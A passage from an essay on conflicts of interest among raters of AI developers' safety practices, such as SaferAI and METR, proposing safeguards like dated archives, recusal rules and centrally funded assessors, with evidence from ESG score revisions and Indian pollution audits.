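Raters can also change past scores without favouring anybody. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared copies of Refinitiv's sustainability scores that researchers had downloaded at different times. The scores for the same companies in the same past years had changed, and the rewriting was continuing. Higher scores were followed by better stock returns in the rewritten data but not in the original data, so whether the scores appeared to predict returns depended on when an investor had downloaded them. A new method is a legitimate reason to recalculate old scores, but investors in those earlier years could have used only the originals.

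### Conflicts of interest among AI raters

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework, and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this. Even if the scorers were fair, G42 would still have had an advantage, because its advisers knew what SaferAI looked for in a framework. The advice may also have made the framework better. Readers can at least check G42's marks against the published quotations, but SaferAI could also have had someone outside the organisation score G42.

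One contributor to the 2025 Transparency Index joined Google after the scoring ended. Nothing suggests that this affected Google's score of 41, which was almost exactly the average. But people usually think about a new job before they start it, so a conflict of interest can begin before the move. METR handled a similar case more thoroughly. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

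Funding and beliefs can also influence a rating. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015. Anthropic came first in the 2026 Index and xAI seventh, so the ranking fits a suspicion of bias towards Anthropic but not towards xAI. The outside panel that sets the grades gives real protection against interference by donors, but less against shared beliefs, because the Institute campaigns against superintelligence and chooses both the panel and the indicators.

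Assessors have financial ties as well. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, although the companies supply the computing power. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings may be excellent, and OpenAI's researchers are their main audience, but a rater should hesitate to treat the findings as independent confirmation.

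### Safeguards for the rater

Dated archives are the cheapest protection against rewritten scores. A rater can deposit each edition, including every indicator mark, with a library on the day of publication and log every later correction with a reason. Leaders asked for the changes to *Doing Business* before publication, so a log that started when staff finished collecting the data would have made those changes harder to hide. A rater of AI developers should therefore freeze its marks and method before anyone calculates the ranks.

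Publishing the evidence lets outsiders find errors that the rater does not want to find. Where a company has shared evidence in confidence, the rater can publish a list of the confidential material it relied on and the marks that depended on it, much as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

Companies need a right of appeal, but appeals bias scores upward, because a company will challenge a mark that is too low and stay quiet about one that is too high. Scores in the 2025 Transparency Index rose by almost ten points on average after companies had seen them. Many of the corrections were no doubt deserved, but companies with large policy teams can contest more marks. To balance this, the rater could let researchers, employees and rival companies challenge high marks on the same terms, and have someone who didn't set the original mark decide each challenge.

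Recusal is harder in a field this small because many of the people qualified to judge a safety framework have worked for a developer, advised one or applied for a job at one. A rater that excluded them all might have nobody left who understood the evidence. It can instead bar people from scoring a company that has employed or paid them within a set period, such as the past two years, publish the remaining ties, and report whether the ranking changes when it leaves out each scorer in turn.

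The best evidence for separate funding comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

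The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the separate funding would have achieved without the repeated measurements. An inspection of an AI developer is also harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney. But a central fund for AI assessors, with contributions that don't depend on the results, would remove the developer's choice of who inspects it. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and OpenAI approves the individual staff Transluce sends.
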